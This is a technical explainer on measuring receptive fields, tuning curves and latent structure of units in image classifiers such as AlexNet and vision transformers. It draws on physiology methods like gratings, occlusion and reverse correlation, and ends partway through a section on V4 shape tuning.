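# Measuring receptive fields and latent structure of units in image classifiers

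## Units, receptive fields and tuning curves

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "goldfish" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels for a set of labelled photographs, but nobody specifies what the intermediate steps should compute. To find out what they compute, researchers borrow a method from the physiology of vision. They show the trained network pictures whose properties they control, such as an arc at a known angle, and record how strongly each part of the network responds. The responses of a single part indicate what kind of picture it responds to. The responses of many parts can reveal a quantity that they encode jointly, such as the angle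 of the arc.

### From pixels to activations

A colour image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network's first layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights, perhaps three pixels wide and three high. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It repeats this calculation across the whole image, shifting the filter by a pixel or two each time. The result is a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the image resembles the filter.

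A layer has many filters and therefore many channels. Each later layer applies its own filters to the stacked channels of the layer before it. Most networks also shrink the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The final layers convert the last maps into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

A *unit* is one channel of a layer or, where position matters, that channel at one place on the map. Its *activation* is the single number found there. In most convolutional classifiers that number is the weighted sum after one further operation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

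activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs under the filter, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Without a nonlinear step like this one, a stack of convolutional layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

The ReLU also discards information. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) examined a unit that responds to curved lines and found that its sum before the ReLU averages about −200 across a large set of photographs and is above zero in only 11 percent of cases. A picture without any curve leaves the sum near zero, while a curve facing the wrong way drives it far below. Both can come out of the ReLU as exactly 0, in which case the next layer cannot distinguish them. Researchers can still use the sum before the ReLU to see how close the unit came to responding.

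### Two meanings of "receptive field"

In this research, *receptive field* can refer to the places in an image where a unit responds or to the values of some stimulus property at which it responds. The two uses are easy to confuse because both describe where a unit responds.

Take a unit that prefers an arc at 30 degrees, meaning only that its activation is highest for such an arc. Let the angle stand for the direction in which the arc bulges, so that it runs through a full 360 degrees before the picture repeats. (A straight bar looks the same after 180.)

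A unit's *image receptive field* is the region of the input image that can change its activation. In a network with three-by-three filters, a second-layer unit depends on a three-by-three patch of first-layer values, each of which depends on a three-by-three patch of pixels. If the filters move one position at a time, the second-layer unit's image receptive field is five pixels wide, and the width grows with each further layer. If the 30-degree unit's image receptive field is a square 50 pixels wide, an arc outside that square cannot affect the unit, whatever its angle.

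When the arc stays in the middle of the square and only its angle changes, the possible angles form a *stimulus space*, the set of values that the controlled properties of the test images can take. The part of this space in which the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold is its *stimulus-space receptive field*. Some images with curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation of Cammarata and colleagues' curve unit left that unit near zero, and curves turned further produced its most negative sums. If the 30-degree unit behaves likewise and the threshold is zero, its stimulus-space receptive field runs from −15 to 75 degrees, a quarter of the circle.

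Plotting the activation against the angle gives the unit's *tuning curve*: activation as a function of one controlled stimulus property, with everything else held fixed. An idealised formula with the right shape is

f(θ) = max(0, (cos(θ − 30°) − cos 45°) / (1 − cos 45°))

which equals 1 at the preferred angle, about 0.79 at 20 degrees to either side, and 0 from 45 degrees outwards. The outer max is the ReLU again. If the experimenter raises the threshold from zero to half the maximum, the stimulus-space receptive field shrinks to about 31 degrees on either side of the peak. A stated width therefore means little unless the threshold comes with it.

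A convolutional channel applies the same filter at every position, so its units at different positions have different image receptive fields but the same tuning curve, except near the edges of the image.

The word "tuning" comes from radio. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a nerve cell that responds to a limited range of some stimulus property to a radio receiver tuned to one station. They warn against treating a tuning curve as a mechanism. The curve describes how the response depends on one property, but it doesn't show how the cell produces that dependence or what else affects the response.

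### Slits of light and the visual cortex

Physiologists used both kinds of measurement half a century before anyone applied them to InceptionV1. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied anaesthetised cats, recording from single cells in the first cortical area that handles vision. They took the term "receptive field" from Hartline's 1938 work on the retina and used it to mean the area of the retina where light could influence a cell's firing. They mapped each field by shining a small spot of light, typically one degree of visual angle across, on one place after another and marking where the firing rose or fell. The two studied 45 of several hundred cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

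One of these cells responded weakly to a small spot of light in the centre of its field and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow upright slit of light, one degree by eight, activated it strongly. The same slit had no effect when horizontal, but as Hubel and Wiesel turned it back towards the vertical, the response appeared and rose quickly to its maximum. The map of the field showed an upright excitatory strip between two inhibitory regions, which explains these responses. An upright slit filled the strip and missed the inhibitory regions, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory regions.

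Hubel and Wiesel discovered the preference for orientation by accident. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that about a month into the experiments the cells would not respond to spots at all. Then, as the two were sliding a glass plate with a black dot on it into the projector, one cell suddenly fired rapidly. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only within a narrow range of orientations. For months the two suspected an optical artefact. In Hubel's account, they ruled this out by recording several cells in a row along one electrode track and finding different best orientations, which a flaw in the optics would be unlikely to produce.

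Hubel and Wiesel later described "complex" cells, which respond to a line of the right orientation almost anywhere in the receptive field. These cells show why the two meanings need separate names, because they remain selective for the line's angle even when its position changes. Hubel reports that an experimenter using only a slide projector could find the best orientation of a typical complex cell to within 5 to 10 degrees.

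A cell with an excitatory strip and inhibitory flanks behaves much like a filter with positive weights in the middle and negative weights on either side. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes the standard model of such cells as a weighted sum of the stimulus followed by a threshold. A first-layer unit in a classifier has the same form. Its weights have the same layout as the image, so one can view them as a picture of what the unit responds to. Deeper in a network, a unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier nonlinear steps, and its weights no longer form such a picture. This is a large part of why researchers test deep units with stimuli.

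Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argue for using drawn stimuli in physiology, even though photographs are plentiful and closer to what eyes and classifiers normally receive. In photographs, properties occur together: a horizontal edge is often a horizon, and a horizon often has a bright sky above it. If a cell responds to many such pictures, the recordings alone cannot show whether it is responding to the edge, the brightness or something else correlated with both. In a drawing, the experimenter can change one property and leave the others alone. Rust and Movshon also argue that every refinement of the standard model of these cortical cells up to 2005 came from experiments with artificial stimuli rather than natural images. They would keep natural images for testing a finished model and for first exploring brain areas about which little is known.

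Virgili and Marre point out that to measure a tuning curve, a researcher must first guess which property matters. Retinal cells of different types can also respond alike to simple patterns but differently to natural scenes, so their tuning curves may hide the distinction. The Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* describes a trade-off between synthetic images, whose results may not carry over to natural scenes, and natural images, which make specific hypotheses hard to isolate. It also stresses that recording time is scarce. This hardly matters for a classifier, since a researcher can run very many images of both kinds through it and read every weight. But the doubt about whether results from synthetic images carry over to natural ones is as serious for networks as for retinas.

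### Several units, one angle

A single unit's activation leaves the stimulus ambiguous. If the 30-degree unit has an activation of 0.79, the arc may be at 10 degrees or at 50, because the tuning curve is symmetric about its peak. A second unit with the same curve centred on 60 degrees would have an activation of 0.95 for an arc at 50 degrees and 0 for an arc at 10 degrees, so the two activations together identify the angle. A set of units whose broad, overlapping tuning curves jointly specify a value is called a *population code*. Twelve units spaced 30 degrees apart would cover the whole circle, with two or three of them active for any arc.

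The gain goes beyond resolving ties. Suppose that each activation also varies a little for reasons unrelated to the angle. In a brain this is noise. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so there the variation would come from differences in texture, brightness or thickness between one arc and another. How small a change of angle could an observer of the activations detect? Kriegeskorte and Wei review the standard measure, Fisher information. For additive Gaussian noise of variance one it equals the squared slope of the tuning curve, and for units with independent noise the values add up:

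J(θ) = f₁′(θ)² + f₂′(θ)² + … + fₙ′(θ)²

The smallest detectable difference can be no lower than a constant divided by √J.

A unit best distinguishes similar angles where its tuning curve is steep. The 30-degree unit is most active at exactly 30 degrees, but its curve is flat there, so it doesn't help distinguish 30 degrees from 31. Its neighbours at 0 and 60 degrees supply all of the information. For an arc at 50 degrees, the formula above gives the twelve-unit family nearly five times the Fisher information of the 30-degree unit alone, which cuts the bound on the detectable difference by more than half. Broad tuning makes a single unit look imprecise, but it lets the flanks of several curves cover the same angle.

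Suppose someone records the responses of the twelve units to a thousand arcs and then loses the list of angles. Each row of the remaining table has twelve numbers, which do not vary freely. For example, whenever the 30-degree unit is at 0.79, the 60-degree unit is at either 0.95 or 0. The missing angle explains all of these regularities. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity that no label in the data records but that accounts for how the responses of many units vary together. The angle of a curve is latent for image classifiers because their training labels name objects. Later work shows that the pattern of overlap between stimulus-space receptive fields can be enough to recover the shape of the underlying space.

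Each row of the same table is also a point in a space with twelve axes, one per unit. As the arc turns through 360 degrees, the point moves smoothly around a closed loop. A *manifold* is a smooth, usually curved set of points that has few dimensions of its own but may lie in a space with many. The loop is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. If the experimenter also varied the arc's curvature, the points would generally spread over a two-dimensional surface.

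Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the joint responses of two cells trace a perfect circle when their tuning curves are sinusoidal and 90 degrees apart. With other tuning curves, the path can cross itself, so that two different stimuli produce the same pair of responses. Adding a third cell can separate them. With ReLU units, a whole range of stimuli can produce the same responses. The 30-degree and 60-degree units are both at zero for every arc between 105 and 345 degrees, so two thirds of the circle maps to one point. Only a family of units that covers all the angles produces a proper loop.

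Two other results from their review matter for finding such loops in real networks. First, narrow tuning curves bend the loop more sharply, so a flat subspace needs more dimensions to contain most of it, and a single latent variable can occupy many directions of activation space. Second, different sets of tuning curves can produce the same shape, because rotating all the points together changes the individual tuning curves but preserves every distance between points. The shape alone therefore does not determine what each unit responds to.

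### The networks

Most of the measurements concern a few models. AlexNet won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. Google researchers introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014. It applies filters of several sizes in parallel within a layer, and a name such as 3b:379 denotes channel 379 of layer 3b. Vision transformers, in wide use since 2020, divide the image into square patches and update the representation of each patch using information from all the others, so the image receptive field can span the entire picture from the first layer on. Meta released DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on images without labels, in 2025. Its largest member is a vision transformer.

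## Finding the part of the image that drives a unit

Hubel and Wiesel found each cell's receptive field by moving a small spot of light around. A researcher who wants to test a network unit with drawn shapes also has to find its field first but, unlike the physiologists, can tell from the network's design which pixels can affect the unit at all. Researchers have measured which of those pixels matter in practice by covering parts of the image, computing gradients and averaging random noise.

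### The limit set by the architecture

Each layer widens the image receptive field by its filter width minus one, counted in steps of the layer's own input grid. One such step can span several pixels. If earlier layers moved their filters by more than one position at a time, a distance called the stride, then neighbouring grid values lie as many pixels apart as the product of the earlier strides. The width of the field in pixels is therefore

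r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

where the k's are the filter widths and the s's the strides. Pooling layers count in the same way as convolutions. A ReLU works on one value at a time and adds nothing.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier that begins with a 7×7 convolution with stride 2, followed by 3×3 pooling with stride 2. Each unit in the first convolution depends on a 7×7 patch of the image. Pooling adds two steps of 2 pixels to the patch's width and height, so a pooled unit depends on an 11×11 patch. A 3×3 convolution after the pooling would add two steps of 4 pixels, making the patch 19×19.

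The same numbers, together with the padding (the zeros that most networks add around the edge of each map), determine the position of the field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive formulas for both edges of the field. Suppose the three layers above have padding of 3, 1 and 1. Counting from zero, the unit in column 10 depends on pixels 31 to 49 and is centred on pixel 40. The unit in column 0 is centred on the first pixel, so nearly half of its field lies in the padding.

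In networks with parallel branches, such as the Inception family, a unit's receptive field is as wide as that of the widest branch if all branches are aligned. If they are not, two units of the same channel can have fields of different widths. Araujo and colleagues give a toy network in which one output depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five.

The calculation is exact, but the limit is too loose to be very useful for deep networks. Araujo and colleagues computed a limit of 195 pixels for the last map of AlexNet, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. ImageNet classifiers usually take images between about 220 and 300 pixels wide, so the limit rules out little or none of the image in the two later networks. It also doesn't show how much each pixel affects the unit.

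The name "receptive field" often refers to this limit even in recent work. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WBMM*, report a "7.8× larger per-layer receptive field" for a fast large-filter operation. That figure is the ratio of the area of a 14×14 window to that of a 5×5 one, and can be calculated without running an image through a network. The term "effective receptive field" is also ambiguous. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use it for every pixel that could influence a unit, whereas most later authors mean the pixels with a measurable influence.

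### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and, at each position, recorded the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer and the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In a picture of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a picture of a car, the channel responded most to lettering on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct label depended most on a wheel. An occlusion map of the classifier's output therefore cannot replace a map of the unit. Because Zeiler and Fergus summed the channel over all positions, their maps show which objects in a photograph drive the channel, but not the size of any one unit's receptive field.

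In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to find which part of an image drives a single unit. They studied two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to label objects and the other to label scenes such as bedrooms. For each unit, they selected the images from a set of 200,000 that activated it most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each image and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11×11 patch of random pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. They recorded the change in activation at each spot to produce a discrepancy map for the image. They then centred each map on the unit's position and averaged the maps.

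| Layer | Architectural limit (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

By the last pooling layer, the measured field is a little over a third as wide as the limit and covers about 14 percent of its area. The two networks give similar results, although they learned different tasks. The measurements vary more from unit to unit in deeper layers, so each deep unit needs to be measured individually.

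Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to crop the images that activated each unit most strongly, keeping only the region that drove the unit. Using these crops, paid annotators identified many units in the scene network that respond to particular objects, even though the training labels named only scenes.

Occlusion has several weaknesses. A patch changes the activation whenever it overlaps a sensitive pixel, so the map is blurred by up to the width of the patch. In pool1, where the patch is more than half as wide as the limit, some of the measured 18 pixels may be due to this blur. The patch also adds its own edges, which can excite a unit that responds to edges. And if either of two parts of an image is enough to activate the unit, covering only one of them doesn't change the activation, so the map wrongly shows both as irrelevant.

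Occlusion is also slow, because it requires running the network thousands of times per image. To save time, the algorithm in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) computes the architectural limit on the receptive field's size, then places patches only where a field of that size fits inside the picture. If the limit is larger than the picture, there are no such positions.

### Gradients and the effective receptive field

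A gradient measures how much a unit's activation would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight adjustments during training, can compute this for every pixel at once. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, set the gradient to 1 at the central unit of a map and 0 at all the others, then backpropagate to the pixels. They average over many inputs because the gradient usually depends on the image. The effective receptive field is the region where the influence is more than negligible. To measure its size, they count the pixels whose value exceeds about 4.6 percent of the value at the centre.

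The influence is strongest in the middle of the field because central pixels have more routes to the unit. Along a single row, with two layers of filters three wide, the five pixels that can affect the unit have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to it. With twenty such layers, a pixel at the edge still has one route, while the central pixel has about 377 million.

If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes. Counting routes is then the same as adding up n independent random steps, and by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its standard deviation for n layers with filters of width k is

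σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

Twenty 3×3 layers with stride 1 have an architectural limit of 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels, but σ is only √(20 × 8/12), or about 3.7 pixels. The central 15×15 square carries roughly 92 percent of the influence, though it covers only 13 percent of the 41×41 field. With eighty layers, the limit nearly quadruples to 161 pixels while σ only doubles to 7.3, so the region that carries most of the influence grows with depth but covers a smaller share of the architectural field.

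Trained networks do not have equal weights, so Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights. They use the variance of the gradient because its average is zero when random weights take both signs. For ReLU networks, they also assume that the gradients are independent of the weights. Their simulations come close to the theory. On logarithmic axes, the size of the field grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, where square-root growth would give 0.5, and its share of the limit fell at a slope of −0.43.

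Training changes the size of a unit's effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes. Its top units had a limit of 505 pixels, but their effective receptive fields were about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. The random-weight theory explains why fields are much smaller than the limit, but it doesn't predict how much training changes them, so the size of a particular trained unit's field has to be measured.

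If a unit's weighted sum is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and a small change to any pixel leaves it at zero, so the gradient map is blank. This would happen with most photographs for the curve unit described earlier. Taking the gradient of the sum before the ReLU avoids this for the unit itself, but not for the ReLUs in the layers below it. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a unit's response to some part of the picture has levelled off, the gradient there is near zero, although covering that part might remove the response entirely. Gradient maps and occlusion maps of the same unit can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

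### Averaging random noise

Reverse correlation is an old technique in physiology that reached deep classifiers late. The experimenter presents many images of random noise and averages them, giving more weight to those that produced a stronger response:

average = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Each x is a noise image, with mid-grey as zero, and each y is the activation it produced. Suppose the unit is a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Noise images that resemble its weights produce a large y, so their shared pattern remains in the average. The rest of the noise cancels out, including all pixels outside the field. The average is a faint copy of the weights, which shows where the unit responds and to what.

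The noise has to be white, meaning that no pixel's value is related to any other's, and equally likely to vary in every direction, as Gaussian white noise is. Photographs don't meet these conditions. The correlations in natural scenes make reverse correlation give the wrong answer for any neuron with a nonlinear response, so *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* proposes an alternative method called *maximally informative dimensions*.

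Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million random images to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny photographs. The averages for single units showed oriented edges and similar patterns, which Borji and Lin report matched the trained filter weights. In the photograph network, some ReLU units yielded no usable average, so they replaced its ReLUs with a smooth function that also passes negative values. The averages for that network therefore describe a modified version of it.

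Deep units are harder still, because random noise hardly ever contains anything they respond to. In a related experiment on whole ImageNet classifiers, Borji and Lin used a million images made of random striped patches, which have more structure than white noise. GoogLeNet assigned all of them to the same category, leaving the other 999 empty. The test was harsh because the images were 32 pixels wide and the networks had trained on 224-pixel images. Borji and Lin expect better results from more samples.

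Taking more samples doesn't help with a unit that ignores the sign of contrast. Such a unit might respond equally to a dark line on a light background and a light line on a dark background, with activation |w·x|, the absolute value of the weighted sum. For every noise image x, the negative −x is just as likely and produces the same activation y, so their contributions to the average, yx and −yx, cancel. The average comes out uniformly grey, even in the middle of the field, and an experimenter might conclude that the unit responds to nothing.

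The remedy is to look at how the effective noise images vary instead of at their average. The covariance version of the method computes

Λ = (1/Σyᵢ) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

where μ is the weighted average from before. Take a unit with activation (w·x)², weights of length one and Gaussian noise of variance one. In the weighted sample the variance is 3 along the pattern w and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so w stands out, though its sign remains undetermined. Borji and Lin set out this formula but left its use on networks to future work.

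### Large filters and vision transformers

The early measurements come from networks that stack many small filters, and the bell-shaped field depends on that stacking. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared gradient maps of ResNet-101, which uses 3×3 filters, with those of SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, which use very large ones. The large filters widened the field but made its shape less smooth. Some distant regions had an unexpectedly strong influence, and elsewhere near and distant pixels had about equal influence. A stimulus placed at the centre of such a field may miss part of what drives the unit.

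Wang and Xi argue that the bell shape is worth keeping, and they built a network with 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 filters to preserve it. One version reached 82.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.8 percent with filters of size 27 to 31. This is weak evidence that the shape itself helps, because changing the filters changes much else about the network. Filter size also affects the field when filters are added to a model that has already been trained. *LKA* (2025) reports that adding small convolutional modules to a pre-trained transformer widened its effective receptive field.

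The architecture of a vision transformer lets a unit depend on any pixel, so only measurement can show whether the unit is local or global. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) applied the gradient method to transformers with four to six layers and images 64 pixels wide. They trained the models without labels on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before birth. Receptive fields were about the same size in every layer before training. After training, they grew from layer to layer, and this growth was greater in models trained on more images. Training alone can therefore produce the layer-by-layer growth that is built into convolutional networks, at least in small models trained on such unusual images.

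Earlier findings reviewed in *Beyond Compression* (2026) indicate that some patch positions in large transformers come to hold information about the whole image and lose much of what was in their own patch. For units at these positions, location on the grid is a poor guide to where to place the stimulus. It is also unclear what should count as a unit. *IRIS* (2026), a test of orientation tuning in vision transformers, compares three ways of reading out a response because these models have no obvious equivalent of a single cell.

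### Placing the test stimulus

An experimenter can calculate the centre of a convolutional unit's receptive field from the network's architecture and measure the field's usable size with gradients or occlusion. Skipping this step can produce a tuning curve that looks clean but is wrong.

A unit with an effective receptive field 15 pixels across might respond equally to short arcs at any angle. Suppose an experimenter draws an arc with a radius of 20 pixels through the centre of the field, then rotates it about the centre of its circle instead of its own midpoint. The arc slides along the circle as it turns. After about 22 degrees its midpoint has left the field, and the activation soon falls to zero. The plot then wrongly shows a sharp preference for one angle.

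An arc of the wrong size can be just as misleading. Suppose a different unit, with a field of the same width, does prefer arcs that bulge towards 30 degrees, and the experimenter tests it with a correctly centred arc with a radius of 60 pixels. Within the field, that arc departs from a straight line by less than half a pixel, so turning it by 180 degrees barely changes the pixels there. The tuning curve therefore has a second peak at 210 degrees, even though the unit can tell the two directions apart when tested with a smaller arc.

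## Testing network units with gratings and shape sets

Once a stimulus is centered in a unit's receptive field and suitably sized, the experimenter must choose what it shows. Physiologists had settled on striped patterns for the early visual cortex and on sets of shapes or objects for later areas. From 2016 on, researchers showed the same kinds of pictures to trained image classifiers so they could compare network units with recorded neurons on each test. The results depend on how they reduced hundreds of activations to a single curve or number.

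### The grating protocol

A sinusoidal grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other. Four numbers describe it: the orientation of the stripes, their spatial frequency (how many cycles fit across the image), their phase (how far they are shifted sideways) and their contrast. To measure orientation tuning, the experimenter chooses some values of each, draws a grating for every combination, places it in the unit's image receptive field and records the activation. *IRIS*, the test of vision transformers mentioned earlier, uses 36 orientations, 4 phases and 5 spatial frequencies at full contrast, for a total of 720 gratings.

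The recordings for one unit then form a block of 720 numbers, but a tuning curve over orientation needs only 36. Phase and spatial frequency are nuisance parameters, which affect the activation but should not affect the curve. The experimenter can average over them or keep the value that gives the strongest response.

When a grating is shown at four phases, a unit that responds only to a light stripe exactly in the middle might give activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while one that responds equally wherever the stripes fall, like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, gives 1 at all four. Taking the maximum gives 1 for both units, and averaging gives 0.25 and 1. *IRIS* squares the four values, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 0.5 and 1. However, activations in a transformer can be negative, and squaring discards the sign, so an orientation that drives a unit far below zero looks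 the same as one that drives it far above.

Averaging over spatial frequencies can hide a unit's orientation preference. Suppose a unit's responses at orientations of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 8, 4, 1 and 3 at one frequency, and 4 at every orientation for four other frequencies. Averaged over all five frequencies, the responses are 4.8, 4.0, 3.4 and 3.8, so the preference looks much weaker. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which applies gratings to network models of mouse visual cortex, averages over both phase and frequency. *IRIS* instead uses the frequency at which each unit is most selective for orientation. This preserves the preference in the example, but a unit with erratic responses could look selective at one of the five frequencies by chance, so any significance test has to account for how the frequency was chosen.

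The simplest summary of the finished curve is the angle at its peak. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, used this measure on a classifier whose units each learn their own weights instead of sharing a filter across positions. They presented gratings of different angles and phases to the first layer and recorded the angle at which each unit responded most. Preferred angles changed smoothly from one unit to the next, much as they do across the primate visual cortex. Training had encouraged similar weights in neighbouring units, and a control network trained without this encouragement formed no such map.

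### A number for orientation selectivity

The peak doesn't show how strong the preference is. A common measure treats each response as an arrow, adds up the arrows and compares the length of the result with their total length:

selectivity = |Σ r(θ) exp(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response to a grating at orientation θ, and exp(2iθ) is an arrow of length one pointing at the angle 2θ. The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after half a turn, so 0 and 180 degrees must give the same arrow. Arcs repeat only after a full turn, so for them the arrow is exp(iθ). If the unit responds at only one orientation, the measure is 1. If it responds equally at all orientations, the arrows cancel and the measure is 0.

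For responses of 8, 4, 1 and 3 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the arrows point right, up, left and down. Their sum is 8 − 1 = 7 to the right and 4 − 3 = 1 upwards, so its length is √50, or about 7.07. Dividing by the total response of 16 gives 0.44. The sum points 8 degrees above the horizontal, and halving that angle gives a preferred orientation of about 4 degrees, which lies between two of the tested angles.

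Many physiologists instead compare only the best orientation with the one at right angles to it, which for this unit gives (8 − 1)/(8 + 1) = 0.78. Both measures are called the "orientation selectivity index". *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a study of neurons in the primary visual cortex, uses the circular variance, which is one minus the vector sum, because it is less sensitive to noise. It classifies a neuron as selective if the circular variance is below 0.6 and as unselective if it is above 0.75. The example unit has a circular variance of 0.56, so it narrowly counts as selective.

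The vector sum can give zero selectivity for a unit that responds to two perpendicular orientations and ignores the two between them. Responses of 8, 0, 8 and 0, for example, give arrows of equal length pointing right and left, which cancel. Replacing exp(2iθ) with exp(4iθ) gives a selectivity of 1, because both arrows then point the same way. *Beyond topography* (2025) applies this idea to small classifiers. It records each unit's response to a wedge at 36 positions around a circle and splits the resulting curve into components with one, two or four cycles per turn. A strong four-cycle component indicates four-fold symmetry.

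Negative activations can bring the total in the denominator close to zero, so *IRIS* first subtracts the lowest response on the curve from every response. In the worked example, this leaves the preferred angle unchanged but raises the selectivity from 0.44 to 0.59. The subtraction can also give a nearly flat curve a perfect selectivity score, because responses of 101, 100, 100 and 100 become 1, 0, 0 and 0.

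Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, used another score on VGG-16, a classifier with more layers and smaller filters than AlexNet. They averaged each channel's activations over its whole map, then summed the squared differences between its peak response and its response at each orientation. This score detects the unit with two peaks, but doubling all the activations quadruples it.

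| Responses at 0, 45, 90, 135° | Vector sum | Vector sum after subtracting the minimum | Squared differences from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 1, 3 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 90 |
| 16, 8, 2, 6 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 360 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| 101, 100, 100, 100 | 0.002 | 1 | 3 |

Two studies that both report "orientation selectivity" may thus rank the same units in different orders.

### Rotated objects and many-peaked curves

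Curves with several peaks are common deep in a classifier. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. In one test, Tripp rotated three computer-drawn objects (a bent wire, a scooter and a human head) about their vertical axis, and in another, pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana within the image plane.

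Most of the recorded neurons responded most strongly to one view of a wire object, and their responses fell off on either side in a roughly bell-shaped curve. A minority had two peaks 180 degrees apart, while the network units typically had several peaks. The units also had several peaks for the scooter, an ImageNet category, so the wire's lack of resemblance to anything in the training photographs doesn't seem to explain the difference. For the head, the units behaved more like neurons: some preferred the front view, and others responded about equally to the left and right profiles. In the third-to-last layer of AlexNet, Tripp found some fairly narrow curves whose peaks came in pairs, perhaps because the network was also trained on mirror images of the photographs.

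This evidence comes from inspecting plots. For each object and layer, Tripp plots the first ten units with a peak response above 2 but does not report how many have several peaks. Tripp smooths the plots over three or four neighbouring angles, but this is unlikely to have created the peaks because smoothing tends to merge them.

The networks' responses to changes in size were closer to the brain's. Tripp measured the ratio between the largest and smallest sizes at which a unit's response stays above half its maximum. The most common ratio in AlexNet was about one octave (a factor of two), compared with about one and a half octaves in the neurons. Many units also ranked six shapes in a similar order at different sizes, though few responded most strongly to the same size for all six. Partial occlusion weakened the units' responses much more than the neurons'. The difference was smaller when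 the shape and the patches covering it had different colours, or when Tripp blurred the patches to imitate the moving ones in the monkey experiment.

One of Tripp's tests bears on whether simple drawings can stand in for photographs. Physiologists had taken objects that excited particular neurons and simplified them step by step, for example reducing a striped cat to one striped ball on top of another. Tripp showed the networks twelve pairs of pictures, each with a complex picture and its simplified version. For most pairs, a substantial fraction of the units that responded most to the complex picture responded at least as strongly to the simplified one. The clear exception was a person in a lab coat, reduced to a black circle over a white one.

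### 362 shapes shown to AlexNet

Many neurons in area V4, in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway, respond to one part of an object's outline, such as a sharp corner at the upper left. Pasupathy and Connor established this in 2001 with 51 simple closed shapes, each drawn at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same images to AlexNet. They fitted a single equation to each unit's responses to the whole set, whereas Tripp described tuning curves one property at a time.

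Pospisil and colleagues drew the shapes in white on black, the largest 32 pixels across, so that they fit inside the image receptive fields of every layer but the first, with room to shift position. Since a channel's units share one filter, they tested only the central unit in each convolutional channel, plus every unit in the last three layers, for a total of 22,096. Of these, 13 percent gave zero for every shape and another 7 percent responded to just one image. They excluded units whose responses fell outside the range of sparsity found in the V4 neurons, partly because fits to very sparse units were meaningless.

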